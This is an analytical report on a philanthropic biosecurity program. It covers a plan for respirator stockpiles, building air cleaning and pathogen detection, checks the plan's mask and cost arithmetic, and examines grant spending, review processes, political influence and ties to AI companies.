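Attackers also have a cost advantage. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States spent more than $1 billion on enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that making such a virus might cost between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth as much. A government that tried to buy vaccines against every possible threat would soon run out of money.

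Snyder-Beattie thinks defence is still possible. He imagines an attacker and a defender who can each release a biological or chemical agent into a box with one person inside. The attacker would probably win. But if there are ten people in ten connected boxes and the attacker can infect only the first, the defender can build a wall and protect the other nine. A pathogen has to enter a body to do harm, and no genetic change will let it pass through a solid barrier.

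This argument works better against a fixed list of cures than against medicine in general. Scientists can adapt some vaccine technologies to a new virus once they know its genetic sequence, and Snyder-Beattie himself suspects that medical countermeasures could in theory work against any biological weapon. The harder problem is having them ready in time.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND report (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), estimates how much time there might be to respond to a new airborne disease. It supposes that the disease starts with one infected person and that cases double every 3.43 days, as COVID-19 cases did in China's Hubei province just after the first lockdowns. Half of the 16 million workers the United States most needs would be infected by day 79. The government's ambitious goal is to have a vaccine for everyone 130 days after it detects a threat.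 Even if it met that goal, the vaccine would come too late unless something else slowed the disease.

Some antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria, but Snyder-Beattie estimates that all US antibiotic production, including drugs for farm animals, could protect only about 10% of the population. Those people might need to take the drugs every day for the rest of their lives.

### The four pillars

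Snyder-Beattie's plan has four pillars. Masks and other protective equipment would keep essential workers safe. "Biohardening" would keep pathogens out of buildings or kill them inside. Early detection would give warning of a disease that spread without obvious symptoms. The fourth pillar is new medical countermeasures, which the first three would allow time to develop.

| Pillar | Target | Stated cost |
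|---|---|---|
| Protective equipment | Most of the world's critical workers can get a reusable respirator, rated above 100, within 24 hours | Under $500 million for 30 million respirators in the United States |
| Biohardening | Randomly chosen people, using a guidebook or an AI assistant, can convert a building within two weeks and cut exposure to pathogens from outside by 1,000 to 100,000 times | $5 million to $10 million a year |
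| Detection | The world recognises any new pathogen at least a month before most people would be infected | Under about $100 million a year |
| Medical countermeasures | None stated | None stated |

He thought the first three pillars might provide widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. That is plausible for the United States, where the total comes to roughly $750 million for respirators plus a little over two years of the other two pillars at their highest stated cost.

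The remaining $250 million would not cover everyone else. If other countries needed respirators for the same share of their people, the world would need about 700 million. These would cost nearly $12 billion at the price implied by the American target, and $3.5 billion at $5 each. Unless governments paid for most of them, donors would have to protect far fewer people.

### What two masks can do

Snyder-Beattie favours the elastomeric half-mask, a respirator with a rubbery face seal and replaceable filters. Its protection factor is the concentration of particles outside the mask divided by the concentration inside. A factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in 1% of the particles.

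If an infected person's mask filters the air they breathe out, it lets out one particle in 100. Another person's mask then lets in one in 100 of those, so that person's exposure falls by a factor of 10,000. Many elastomeric masks have a valve that releases breath unfiltered, which limits the reduction to a factor of about 100. Patel and colleagues knew of no major model without such a valve before 2020, but several are now on sale.

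Snyder-Beattie thinks a 10,000-fold reduction might be enough to stop any disease that passes from person to person. Patel and colleagues tested a similar idea with a standard model of infection in indoor air. An infected person's mask reduces what enters the room. Ventilation, filters or disinfection then remove part of it, and the other worker's mask reduces what they inhale. To keep the average worker below one infectious dose, the defences must satisfy

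*P*in × *P*out × *λ* ≥ *d* × *t* × *b* × *r* / *x*

*P*in and *P*out are the protection factors of the two masks, and *λ* is the number of times the air is cleaned per hour. On the other side, *d* is the number of infectious people per cubic metre, *t* the hours of exposure, *b* the air breathed per hour, *r* the infectious particles each infectious person releases per hour, and *x* the number of particles needed to infect someone.

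The researchers chose a severe case in which an emergency worker spends 100 hours in crowded rooms, with one infectious person for every ten cubic metres, and breathes one cubic metre of air an hour. Each infectious person releases 10,000 infectious particles an hour, a single particle is enough to infect, and the particles never decay. The right-hand side is then 0.1 × 100 × 1 × 10,000 / 1, or 100,000.

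| Protection of each mask | Air cleaning needed per hour |
|---|---|
| 200 in both directions | 2.5 air changes |
| 100 in both directions | 10 air changes |
| 200 for the wearer, none for others | 500 air changes |
| 10 in both directions | 1,000 air changes |

In this severe case, two masks with a factor of 100 would therefore be enough only in a very well-ventilated room. Most real diseases would require less. The last two rows call for more air cleaning than any ordinary workplace could achieve, so the plan depends on both filtered exhalation and a good fit.

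RAND's report is a useful check on the reasoning but not fully independent. Open Philanthropy helped pay for it through gifts that RAND could spend as it chose. The acknowledgements also include Damon Binder and Adin Richards, whose research Snyder-Beattie drew on heavily in his post.

### Fit and behaviour

American regulators assign elastomeric half-masks a protection factor of 10, the same as disposable N95 masks. This figure is meant to approximate the protection that the worst-protected 5% of wearers get in a real workplace. Typical protection is much higher in laboratory simulations of work, and one government study measured an average factor of about 200 for at least some models.

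That average was a geometric mean, which gives little weight to a few very bad fits. Patel and colleagues treat 200 as a safe figure because the ordinary average of the protection factors cannot be lower than the geometric mean. But the average dose depends on how much air leaks in, and most of the leakage comes from bad fits. If nine workers in ten had a factor of 200 and the tenth had 10, the group would inhale as much as if everyone had a factor of 69.

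Taking the mask off matters even more. A worker whose mask has a protection factor of 100 and who removes it for 1% of the time, or about five minutes in an eight-hour shift, would inhale twice as much as one who never does. Switching to a mask with a factor of 1,000 would cut that worker's exposure by only about 45%, because most of the remaining exposure would come from those five minutes. The RAND model avoids this problem by assuming that workers never take their masks off indoors at work, and that they eat, drink and sleep only outdoors or in their own homes.

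Snyder-Beattie expects people to wear masks carefully if infection means almost certain death. He admits that health workers dislike the masks because they look frightening, muffle speech and collect condensation. Strong fear would probably make people more careful, but it would also keep some workers at home. Patel and colleagues assume that nobody stays away from work out of fear, though they acknowledge that many people would in a real event.

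Fit also complicates stockpiling. CDC's *Tips for Managing Personal Protective Equipment in Your Stockpile* stresses that buyers need to know which models their workers have been fitted for, because a tight mask that suits one face may leak on another. A philanthropist who sent the same respirator to millions of homes would not know which recipients were well protected. At least some models fit most people on the first attempt, which makes mass distribution more realistic. Patel and colleagues still recommend buying enough fit-testing equipment to test all 16 million workers within a week.

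They also propose a trial in isolated military barracks, comparing the spread of colds and flu in barracks that use masks, air cleaning and other precautions with the spread in barracks that carry on as normal. If these common viruses spread in the protected barracks too, the defences would need redesigning. Success would be less conclusive than failure, because ordinary viruses are much less contagious than the imagined one.

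### Price and supply

Thirty million respirators for $500 million works out at just under $17 each. Snyder-Beattie's table gives a price of $20 to $80, so meeting the target would require a bulk discount or a cheaper design.

| Price each | Basis | Cost of 30 million |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | Some overseas manufacturers claim to make them for less than this | $150 million |
| $10 | The price Snyder-Beattie hopes to reach | $300 million |
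| $17 | Implied by the target | $500 million |
| $25 | Patel and colleagues' estimate for purchases over several years | $750 million |
| $50 | Patel and colleagues' estimate for a rushed order within one year | $1.5 billion |

The total cost depends as much on the number of workers as on the price of each respirator. Snyder-Beattie cites estimates of 12 million to 45 million workers for the United States. At RAND's figure of 16 million, the respirators would cost $400 million even at $25 each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers, which would raise the cost to $1.25 billion at the same price.

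Reusable masks are a much better buy than disposable ones. The national stockpile had about 540 million N95s in 2022, which would last 50 million workers less than 11 days at one a day. Giving 16 million workers a new N95 every day for 130 days would take about 2.1 billion masks and cost $1 billion to $2 billion. A reusable elastomeric mask can last six months without a new filter.

The masks' shelf life is less certain. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that a $10 mask would last 20 years, which works out to 50 cents a year. According to Patel and colleagues, manufacturers' instructions typically allow two to five years for filters and five to ten for facepieces. A $25 mask replaced every five years would cost $5 a year, ten times Snyder-Beattie's figure. That is still cheap for an individual, but supplying 30 million workers would cost $150 million a year, too much for a donor to sustain easily.

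Snyder-Beattie also said that a mask for every American would cost about 1% as much as missile defence, on which the US spends around $10 billion a year. At $10 each, the masks would cost $3.4 billion, about a third of one year's missile defence budget. His comparison is roughly right only if the cost is spread over the full 20 years.

The strongest reason to buy respirators early is that factories could not meet demand during a fast outbreak. Most respirators come from China and the United States, and governments would compete for them. Coefficient Giving has funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiling respirators for critical infrastructure workers. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call also invited people to persuade philanthropists to pay for national stockpiles and governments to build their own.

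### Filters, ultraviolet light and vapours

Masks need to work together with cleaner air. Patel and colleagues estimate that 2.5 air changes an hour in every vital American workplace would require about 10 million simple filter units, each made from a box fan and ordinary filters. These would cost $500 million to $1 billion. Adding masks brings the total for one fast-spreading disease in one country to between $900 million and $1.8 billion, which is close to or above Snyder-Beattie's budget for three pillars.

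Other methods could reduce the number of filters needed. Far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength of around 222 nanometres, can disinfect the air while people are in the room. Snyder-Beattie sees it as a promising way to convert ordinary buildings because it would need little rebuilding. Open Philanthropy says its biosecurity program gave the University of Pretoria $754,525 to study far-UVC.

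Treating air with glycol vapours would use chemicals that factories already make in large quantities. Propylene glycol is used in vapes and theatrical smoke, and triethylene glycol is used to process natural gas. Snyder-Beattie calculates that the United States makes enough triethylene glycol to treat the air in all its industrial buildings and some of its homes. A factory could therefore redirect existing supplies in an emergency, whereas ultraviolet lamps have to be installed beforehand.

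The evidence for vapours is promising but limited. Patel and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which propylene glycol inactivated respiratory viruses and prevented airborne transmission. The study does not establish how well it would work in a busy factory or against bacteria. Snyder-Beattie thinks triethylene glycol seems "extremely safe" to breathe, although he wants more studies. Patel and colleagues say only that such vapours could be used in a crisis without posing an immediate, severe threat to health. That might be good enough in a deadly outbreak, but it would not justify everyday use.

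Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit in Washington, works on protective equipment, far-UVC and glycol vapours. Open Philanthropy gave it $50,000 in general support in 2023 and $900,000 in 2024. Coefficient Giving says it has also supported Blueprint's separate advocacy arm, but does not give an amount. Few other groups do this work. SecureBio's *Physical Defenses* says SecureBio has published reports on far-UVC and protective equipment but has no active research on either.

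Coefficient Giving's 2026 call suggested ways to fill some of the gaps. One was a very cheap device to measure particles inside a respirator, which would let workers check their own fit. Others were filters made from household cloth, an air-freshener gel that would disinfect a room, and studies of whether drug-free nasal sprays reduce the amount of virus in the nose and throat.

### If the air outside is contaminated

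Mirror bacteria might live in soil, dust and water, so people could catch them without meeting anyone infected. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably not more than 80%.

In this situation the masks lose their main advantage, because there is no infected person whose breath a second mask could filter. A mask with a protection factor of 100 therefore reduces exposure by a factor of 100, not 10,000. Snyder-Beattie acknowledges this might not be enough for people working outside. He suggests better respirators, or an improvised hood with a fan that blows filtered air over the mask.

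People would also need safe buildings. Hospitals already filter the air to protect patients with weak immune systems. Doctors kept David Vetter, an American boy born with almost no immune defences, alive for 12 years in sterile enclosures. Finland and Switzerland have shelters for their populations designed to keep out biological and chemical agents, but only about 0.2% of the world's people live in those countries.

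Everyone else would have to adapt ordinary homes. A fan could push filtered air into a house until the pressure inside was slightly higher than outside, so air would leak out through cracks instead of in. Snyder-Beattie suggests people might make filters from household insulation, use the fan in their furnace, and prepare disinfectant from salt water and electricity. He calls the idea speculative. Program staff have explored it further on a blog that, according to *Introducing Defenses in Depth*, covers research "both polished and unpolished".

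His target of a 1,000- to 100,000-fold reduction would be a major achievement, but it would not fully protect people who have to go outside. Suppose someone spends 23 hours a day in a shelter and one hour outside in a mask with a protection factor of 100. The hour outside would be equivalent to breathing outdoor air without a mask for 36 seconds. The 23 hours inside would add 83 seconds at the bottom of the target range, but less than one second at the top. Beyond a certain point, improving the shelter does little for workers who have to go out. They need better protective equipment, and Patel and colleagues suggest fully enclosed suits.

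Nobody knows how many bacteria the air would contain, or therefore how much exposure would be safe. Patel and colleagues recommend stockpiles for an outbreak that spreads quickly between people, but for contaminated air they recommend building and testing prototypes first. They assume the bacteria would take a year to reach full concentration outdoors, which might leave time for some of this work. They describe a year as a lower bound for a severe case, and the spread could be much slower.

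### Finding a disease before people fall ill

Masks and shelters help only if people know they need them. HIV spread for at least two decades before doctors noticed it in 1981, because severe symptoms usually take years to appear. Snyder-Beattie worries about an airborne disease with a similar delay.

He aims to recognise such a disease when about 0.1% of people have had it, or about eight million worldwide. If infections double every three days, that would give about 27 days' warning before half the population has been infected, because growth from 0.1% to 50% takes log₂(500), or about nine, doublings.

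The result depends heavily on the doubling time. For silent spread without precautions, Patel and colleagues use 1.6 days, the doubling time estimated for COVID-19 in China after the country lifted its strict controls. Starting from one person, such a disease would infect half of Americans in 44 days. Detecting it once 0.1% of people had been infected would give only 14 days' warning. A month's warning would require detecting it when about one person in 900,000 had been infected. The researchers are not sure that a disease could spread this fast without causing symptoms.

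SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory, which the program helped fund, is developing the methods for such a system. It sequences genetic material from wastewater and nasal swabs. Its software looks for sequences that become exponentially more common, and for known viruses joined to genetic material that does not belong there, which may be a sign of engineering.

Patel and colleagues used the Observatory's data to estimate what a national system would need to detect a pathogen before it had infected 1% of the population.

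| Source | Samples | Reads per day | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs | 10,000 volunteers a day | 515 million long reads | $129 million |
| Aircraft wastewater | Ten major airports | 90 billion short reads | $131 million |

A read is one fragment of genetic sequence. The two parts together would cost about $260 million a year, well over twice Snyder-Beattie's figure, although his covered initial programs and a stricter target. These estimates are very rough. Patel and colleagues give different numbers in their summary, with 16 million long reads and 145 billion short ones. With 16 million long reads, the swab system would cost about $8 million a year by the same method.

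Better laboratory work could also cut the cost. Genetic material from ordinary bacteria often makes up more than 60% of the sequences in one common kind of wastewater sample, according to Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*. Removing it before sequencing would leave more capacity for finding viruses. Analysis is another bottleneck, because experts still often have to examine samples one at a time.

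Even a perfect detection system would report only that an unfamiliar sequence was spreading, not whether the pathogen was dangerous. Hospitals might have no unusual patients, and officials would have to decide whether to close workplaces and hand out masks because of a disease that had not yet visibly harmed anyone. Snyder-Beattie's target therefore requires the world to recognise the threat, which is harder than detecting it. Laboratories would need to confirm the finding quickly, and governments would need to agree beforehand on what would make them act.

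### What the 2026 call left out

Six months after Snyder-Beattie published the four pillars, his program's call for proposals listed masks, air filters and disinfectant vapours among its core priorities. They did not include two of the pillars, detection by sequencing and medical countermeasures, or ultraviolet light, one of the main technologies for a third. Coefficient Giving warned that it was much less likely to fund proposals in those areas.

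Coefficient Giving did not explain the ranking, but cost may explain where detection placed. A national system of the scale Patel and colleagues describe would cost about $260 million a year, four times what the program gave in 2025. Governments can afford that, and some have started to fund detection. Britain has announced that it will sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections, and the European Union is funding work on wastewater. The call still listed campaigns for government funding of detection among its core priorities, so staff may have decided that a donor's money was better spent on persuading governments than on running the system.

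The program may also be supporting detection through its grantees. Blueprint is offering up to $5 million for better sequencing methods, preferably with results within 12 months. SecureBio helped write the call for proposals. Some of the money may come from Coefficient Giving, but the call does not name a donor.

The call's treatment of ultraviolet light is harder to explain, because the program had funded the technology and still supports Blueprint, which works on it. One possible reason is that the call favoured tools that people could deploy widely at short notice, and far-UVC lamps would take years to manufacture and install. Medical countermeasures are also slow to develop, and companies and governments already spend far more on them than the program could. By contrast, a few donors could buy a respirator stockpile before the end of 2027.

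## How much is spent, on what, and who decides

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity spending has grown about as fast as its spending on AI safety, but from a much smaller base. The public lists of individual grants stop in March 2025, before most of the growth, so it is hard to tell how the new money is divided among AI, respirators and other work.

### Three years of growth

The program gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, according to Coefficient Giving. In the spring, Coefficient Giving had expected to give more than $100 million over the whole year.

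| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety | Biosecurity's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30 million | $168 million | 15% |
| 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | 16% |
| 2026 | Over $150 million by September | Over $1 billion expected for the full year | Not directly comparable |

The two 2026 figures cover different periods. If biosecurity grants continued at the same pace until December, they would reach about $225 million, or 18% of the two portfolios together. This estimate is rough because a few huge grants can make up much of a year's total. In August alone, the organisation committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. The AI figures may also leave out AI policy, since Coefficient Giving describes them as covering technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

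Both budgets slightly more than doubled in 2025, so AI safety did not grow at biosecurity's expense that year. But the AI safety budget is much larger. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new AI safety organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. That grant is about as large as everything the biosecurity program had given by September. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will receive $68 million over three years, more than the biosecurity program gave in 2025.

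Global health also receives far more than biosecurity. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures will give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 through 2028, Reid announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026). The two funders are speeding up their giving overall.

### What the public records leave out

Coefficient Giving reports more than 140 biosecurity grants worth over $260 million on its fund page, but that total is too low. The program has given at least $245 million since the start of 2024, which would leave little more than $15 million for its first nine years, and Johns Hopkins received $16 million in a single 2017 grant. Adding the largest grants published before 2024 to the $245 million gives a minimum of about $340 million. Coefficient Giving does not explain the difference. The figure may include only published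 grants, or staff may seldom update the page.

Grants have been slow to appear in public lists. In November 2025, the latest entry in Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness"* was from March. The last two grants on Open Philanthropy's own list were the same as those on Good Ventures' list. The biosecurity grants on Open Philanthropy's list that appear to date from 2024 total about $18 million, or 60% of that year's spending. Those from 2025 total $9.5 million, or 15% of that year's spending, and none are from 2026. The list is therefore missing nearly nine-tenths of the money given since the start of 2024.

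Open Philanthropy also filed some grants for infectious disease work outside its biosecurity category, so adding up only the grants labelled biosecurity would miss them. It filed its influenza grant to KU Leuven under scientific research, and three grants for work on henipaviruses, including $1.8 million to the drug company Evotec, under "Science Supporting Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness". These four grants total $6.5 million. The much larger Sherlock grant was also outside the biosecurity category.

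Published grant amounts can change over time and differ between sources. In October 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, put Open Philanthropy's biosecurity gift to RAND at $10 million, but Open Philanthropy later listed it at $14 million. Good Ventures' *Center for Health Security — Biosecurity, Global Health Security, Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant as $19.9 million, $330,000 less than Open Philanthropy's figure.

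Since the central grants database closed, outsiders have relied partly on imperfect copies made by others. For example, the entry for a $1.25 million grant in Longterm Wiki's *Nuclear Threat Initiative — Global Catastrophic Biological Risk Reduction (2021)* is labeled "Failed source check".

### Does AI dominate the program?

Ten of the largest published grants from each period allow a rough comparison. The ten from 2015 to 2022 total $67.4 million. Johns Hopkins and NTI received four each, and the other two went to Esvelt's group at MIT and to Georgetown. The ten from 2023 onward, the latest made in early 2025, total $58.8 million. SecureBio received two, and the others went to RAND, Johns Hopkins, NTI, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense and two drug companies, Exscientia and Eradivir.

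The table sorts these grants by the purpose Open Philanthropy gave for them, or by the recipient's main work if the grant was for general support. "Engineered-threat policy" includes any policy grant concerned with biological weapons, gene synthesis or catastrophic biological risk.

| Purpose | 2015–2022 | 2023–early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly AI-related | $0 | $0 |
| Engineered-threat policy | $52.1 million (77%) | $38.1 million (65%) |
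| RAND's gift | None | $14.0 million (24%) |
| Fellowships and degrees | $6.7 million (10%) | None |
| General preparedness | $6.0 million (9%) | None |
| Detection and drugs | $2.6 million (4%) | $6.7 million (11%) |

AI's share is zero in both periods if it includes only work that Open Philanthropy described as AI-related. That is almost certainly too low for the second period, because RAND, SecureBio and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience all work on AI and biology and had some freedom in how they spent their grants. If RAND spent its whole gift on AI, the share would be 24%. If SecureBio and the Centre also spent all their general support on AI, it would be 39%. The true share is probably well below 39%, since all three also do other work.

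The broader count, which covers engineered-threat policy, produces much higher shares. Such work fell from 77% of the money to 65%, or rose to 89% if the gift to RAND is included. Open Philanthropy described that gift as support for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness in general, so either choice is defensible. The earlier share is also generous, because it includes all of the 2017 grant to Johns Hopkins, though the center planned to devote only about a third of its money and staff time to catastrophic risks. The program was concentrating on engineered threats long before it took up AI, so its interest in them is not evidence of a turn toward AI.

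Open Philanthropy's AI program also made four gifts to RAND in 2023 and 2024, totaling $24.5 million, including $2.5 million for technology policy training and research. Not all of this money should count as AI work relevant to biosecurity, because the gifts also paid for a center on China and a graduate school. If it all did count, along with every doubtful grant above, AI's share of the combined total would reach 57%.

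Among the AI program's grants that clearly concerned biology, those of known size were much smaller. The two grants for extending SecureBio's virology test and tracking models' scores totalled less than $56,000. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says the organisation also supported LAB-Bench, a test that developers use to check new models for biological risk, but gives no amount.

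AI dominates the organisation's work on catastrophic risks, with AI safety receiving 84% of the money for AI safety and biosecurity combined in 2025. The published grants do not show that AI also dominates the biosecurity program.

This evidence mostly predates the rapid growth. Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals is a better guide to what staff wanted more recently, though it doesn't show what they spent. Of its 28 example projects, eight explicitly involve AI, nine concern masks, clean air and similar defences, and four concern mirror life. One policy project is counted in all three groups. By this measure, AI and physical defences were the program's two main interests.

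The examples may not reflect how the money is divided. A study of AI safeguards might cost a few hundred thousand dollars, while 30 million respirators would cost hundreds of millions. A large purchase of respirators could make physical defences the biggest expense in 2026 even if most of the grants were for AI. Coefficient Giving has not published a breakdown that would show how much went to each.

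### The share held by Johns Hopkins and NTI

The Johns Hopkins center had received about $55.3 million by 2024, and NTI about $29.5 million. Together that is about a third of the $260 million on the fund page. It is about a quarter of the $340 million minimum, assuming neither has received a large unpublished grant since.

Their share of the largest grants has fallen sharply.

| Recipient | Ten large grants, 2015–2022 | Ten large grants, 2023–early 2025 |
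|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins | 64% | 17% |
| NTI | 29% | 13% |
| Everyone else | 7% | 70% |

These figures exaggerate the early concentration because smaller grants went to a wider range of recipients, but the change is still too large to dismiss. It comes partly from the gift to RAND and the multimillion-dollar grants to SecureBio, the Council on Strategic Risks and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The program now depends less on two institutions, and their views carry less weight in the field it funds.

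### How a grant gets approved in 2026

Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations and typically requires only one approver besides the investigator. It has also dropped steps that caused delay, especially for grants that seem clearly good enough.

Applicants to the 2026 call first submitted no more than 500 words. The program aimed to reply to everyone by the end of June and then spend one to two months investigating the best proposals, so an applicant who met the 11 May deadline could have had a decision by the end of August. Some decisions elsewhere in the organisation were much faster. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an AI safety institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman.

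Grants have grown larger. Coefficient Giving reports that most of its catastrophic-risk grants of more than $20 million date from 2026. In the biosecurity program's published record, only the 2019 Johns Hopkins grant was that large. Staff also encourage strong grantees to ask for more money, including for higher salaries.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can achieve. The biosecurity fund's page lists 11 people, including an operations lead and two researchers. The program gave more than $150 million in eight months, or nearly $14 million per team member. It probably could not have avoided some of the simplification without hiring many more people.

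The argument for acting quickly is strong if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna gave an example of the harm delay can do. In 2019 the organisation identified lead poisoning as a possible area to fund, but it was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more research. Children exposed to lead in the meantime were permanently harmed.

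Less review makes expensive mistakes more likely. Suppose one grant in 20 is worthless and a second reviewer would stop it. On a budget of $150 million, that would save about $7.5 million, far more than several reviewers would cost. The saving would be worth less if review delayed the other 19 grants by months. But some biosecurity grants can cause harm, for instance if a research project publishes details that help an attacker. It would make sense to review those grants more slowly and let a respirator purchase go through quickly. Coefficient Giving has not said whether it does this.

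A short process also gives fewer people the chance to notice a conflict of interest. If an investigator tells only one approver about a relationship, much depends on whether that approver is willing to object.

Outsiders are also less able to catch mistakes than they were when Open Philanthropy explained its grants at length. Tuna defends relying on staff with deep expertise because they are closest to the work, and says funders must make decisions "you can't fully defend yet". That fairly describes funding uncertain projects, but a funder can still publish its reasons for choosing them.

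### Depending on one donor

Tuna argues that philanthropy can take risks because it does not answer to voters or shareholders. That freedom also means few people can correct a large donor who is wrong. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged this problem in AI safety, where it said that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of philanthropic money and that other donors could correct their blind spots. For example, it admitted that it had been slow to see how much progress in AI was raising the value of technical safety research.

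The program holds a similar position in biosecurity, which the post did not discuss. A group that depends on the program as much as the Johns Hopkins center did after the 2017 grant can disagree with it, but may have to lay off staff if the funding ends.

Many of the organisation's leading AI safety grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from a single source. A group that accepts at most half its budget from Good Ventures and raises $2 million elsewhere can take up to $2 million from Good Ventures, and each further dollar from another donor lets it take one more. Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to encourage them to give. Biosecurity groups likewise cannot grow fivefold on Good Ventures' money alone without becoming more dependent on it.

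A donor's identity matters especially in policy work. Coefficient Giving said that some conservative groups might do useful work on AI policy but be a poor fit for Good Ventures, and that groups on the right benefit from donors on the right. This probably applies to biosecurity too, because a law on DNA screening needs support from both American parties. To address this, Coefficient Giving advises other donors, including more than 20 individuals who give to AI safety. That brings in more money, but donors who follow the same advice may overlook the same things.

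### Influence in Washington

The main criticism of Open Philanthropy's political influence came in October 2023, when Politico reported that it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Three senators central to AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The fellow in Senator Todd Young's office specialised in biosecurity, and a spokesperson said the fellow had little involvement in AI policy.

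The story spread quickly, and Fortune (2023) wrote that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". A week after Politico's article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the city within months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Some people funded by Open Philanthropy supported licensing advanced AI, which Raji thought would protect the largest companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had an interest. David Skaggs, who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional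 Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that the organization had played no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many groups that did not share its worries about catastrophe. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones, a claim other experts disputed. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the program would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also wrote in the same document that it valued ideological diversity.

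Open Philanthropy described the fellowship on its own website, so "covertly" goes too far. A 1970 law also allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in government. The stronger complaint is that lawmakers and the public may not have known who was paying the advisers. Horizon would not say what share of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy, which made that harder to find out.

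In a September 2024 letter to RAND, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the committee's senior Republican criticized RAND's role in President Biden's executive order on AI. The senator noted that the order included all six policy recommendations a RAND official had given in testimony to Congress, and demanded an account of RAND's part in the drafting. The senator also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", which is wrong, since most of its money came from Good Ventures. The letter's figure of $16 million for RAND's 2023 funding leaves out the biosecurity gift.

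RAND maintained that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reported RAND's view that sharing research with policymakers is part of its purpose. Critics raised the subject again in 2026 in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. In that article, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He noted that both Biden and Trump had hired AI experts under the 1970 law.

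There is good evidence that people funded by Open Philanthropy had access to lawmakers and helped write policy. None of these reports shows that the funder told them what to recommend. It may not have needed to, because a donor can influence policy by choosing which experts to support.

### Ties to AI companies

The organisation's links to AI companies made the criticism more serious. In 2016 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. In 2021 Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic. By late 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, a senior Open Philanthropy program officer, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. RAND's president, Matheny, belonged to a trust that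 helps oversee Anthropic.

Levine said it was "misguided" to think that the organisation, its donors or its grantees acted for financial gain. He said that the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

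The transfer removed Moskovitz's personal financial interest in Anthropic, but if the charity kept the shares, the money available for grants would still rise and fall with the company's value. A $500 million stake would be more than three times what the biosecurity program gave in the first eight months of 2026.

In October 2026, Coefficient Giving adopted a stricter rule for its own investments, committing to give away shares in AI and biosecurity companies. It still invests in such companies because some important safety and biosecurity work happens there. The Against Malaria Foundation, which will receive the shares, says the gift will not produce cash for some time.

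The commitment is a real safeguard because staff who recommend an investment can no longer expect it to directly increase their own budget. An investment could still do so indirectly. Coefficient Giving has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, so if the shares became very valuable, it might give the charity less and spend the difference elsewhere. The policy applies to future investments by Coefficient Giving, so it does not appear to cover the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz bought earlier. It also does not address marriages, friendships or board seats.

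New donors could reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, but many may have made their fortunes in AI. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Berger, the chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of the companies being examined. According to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs.

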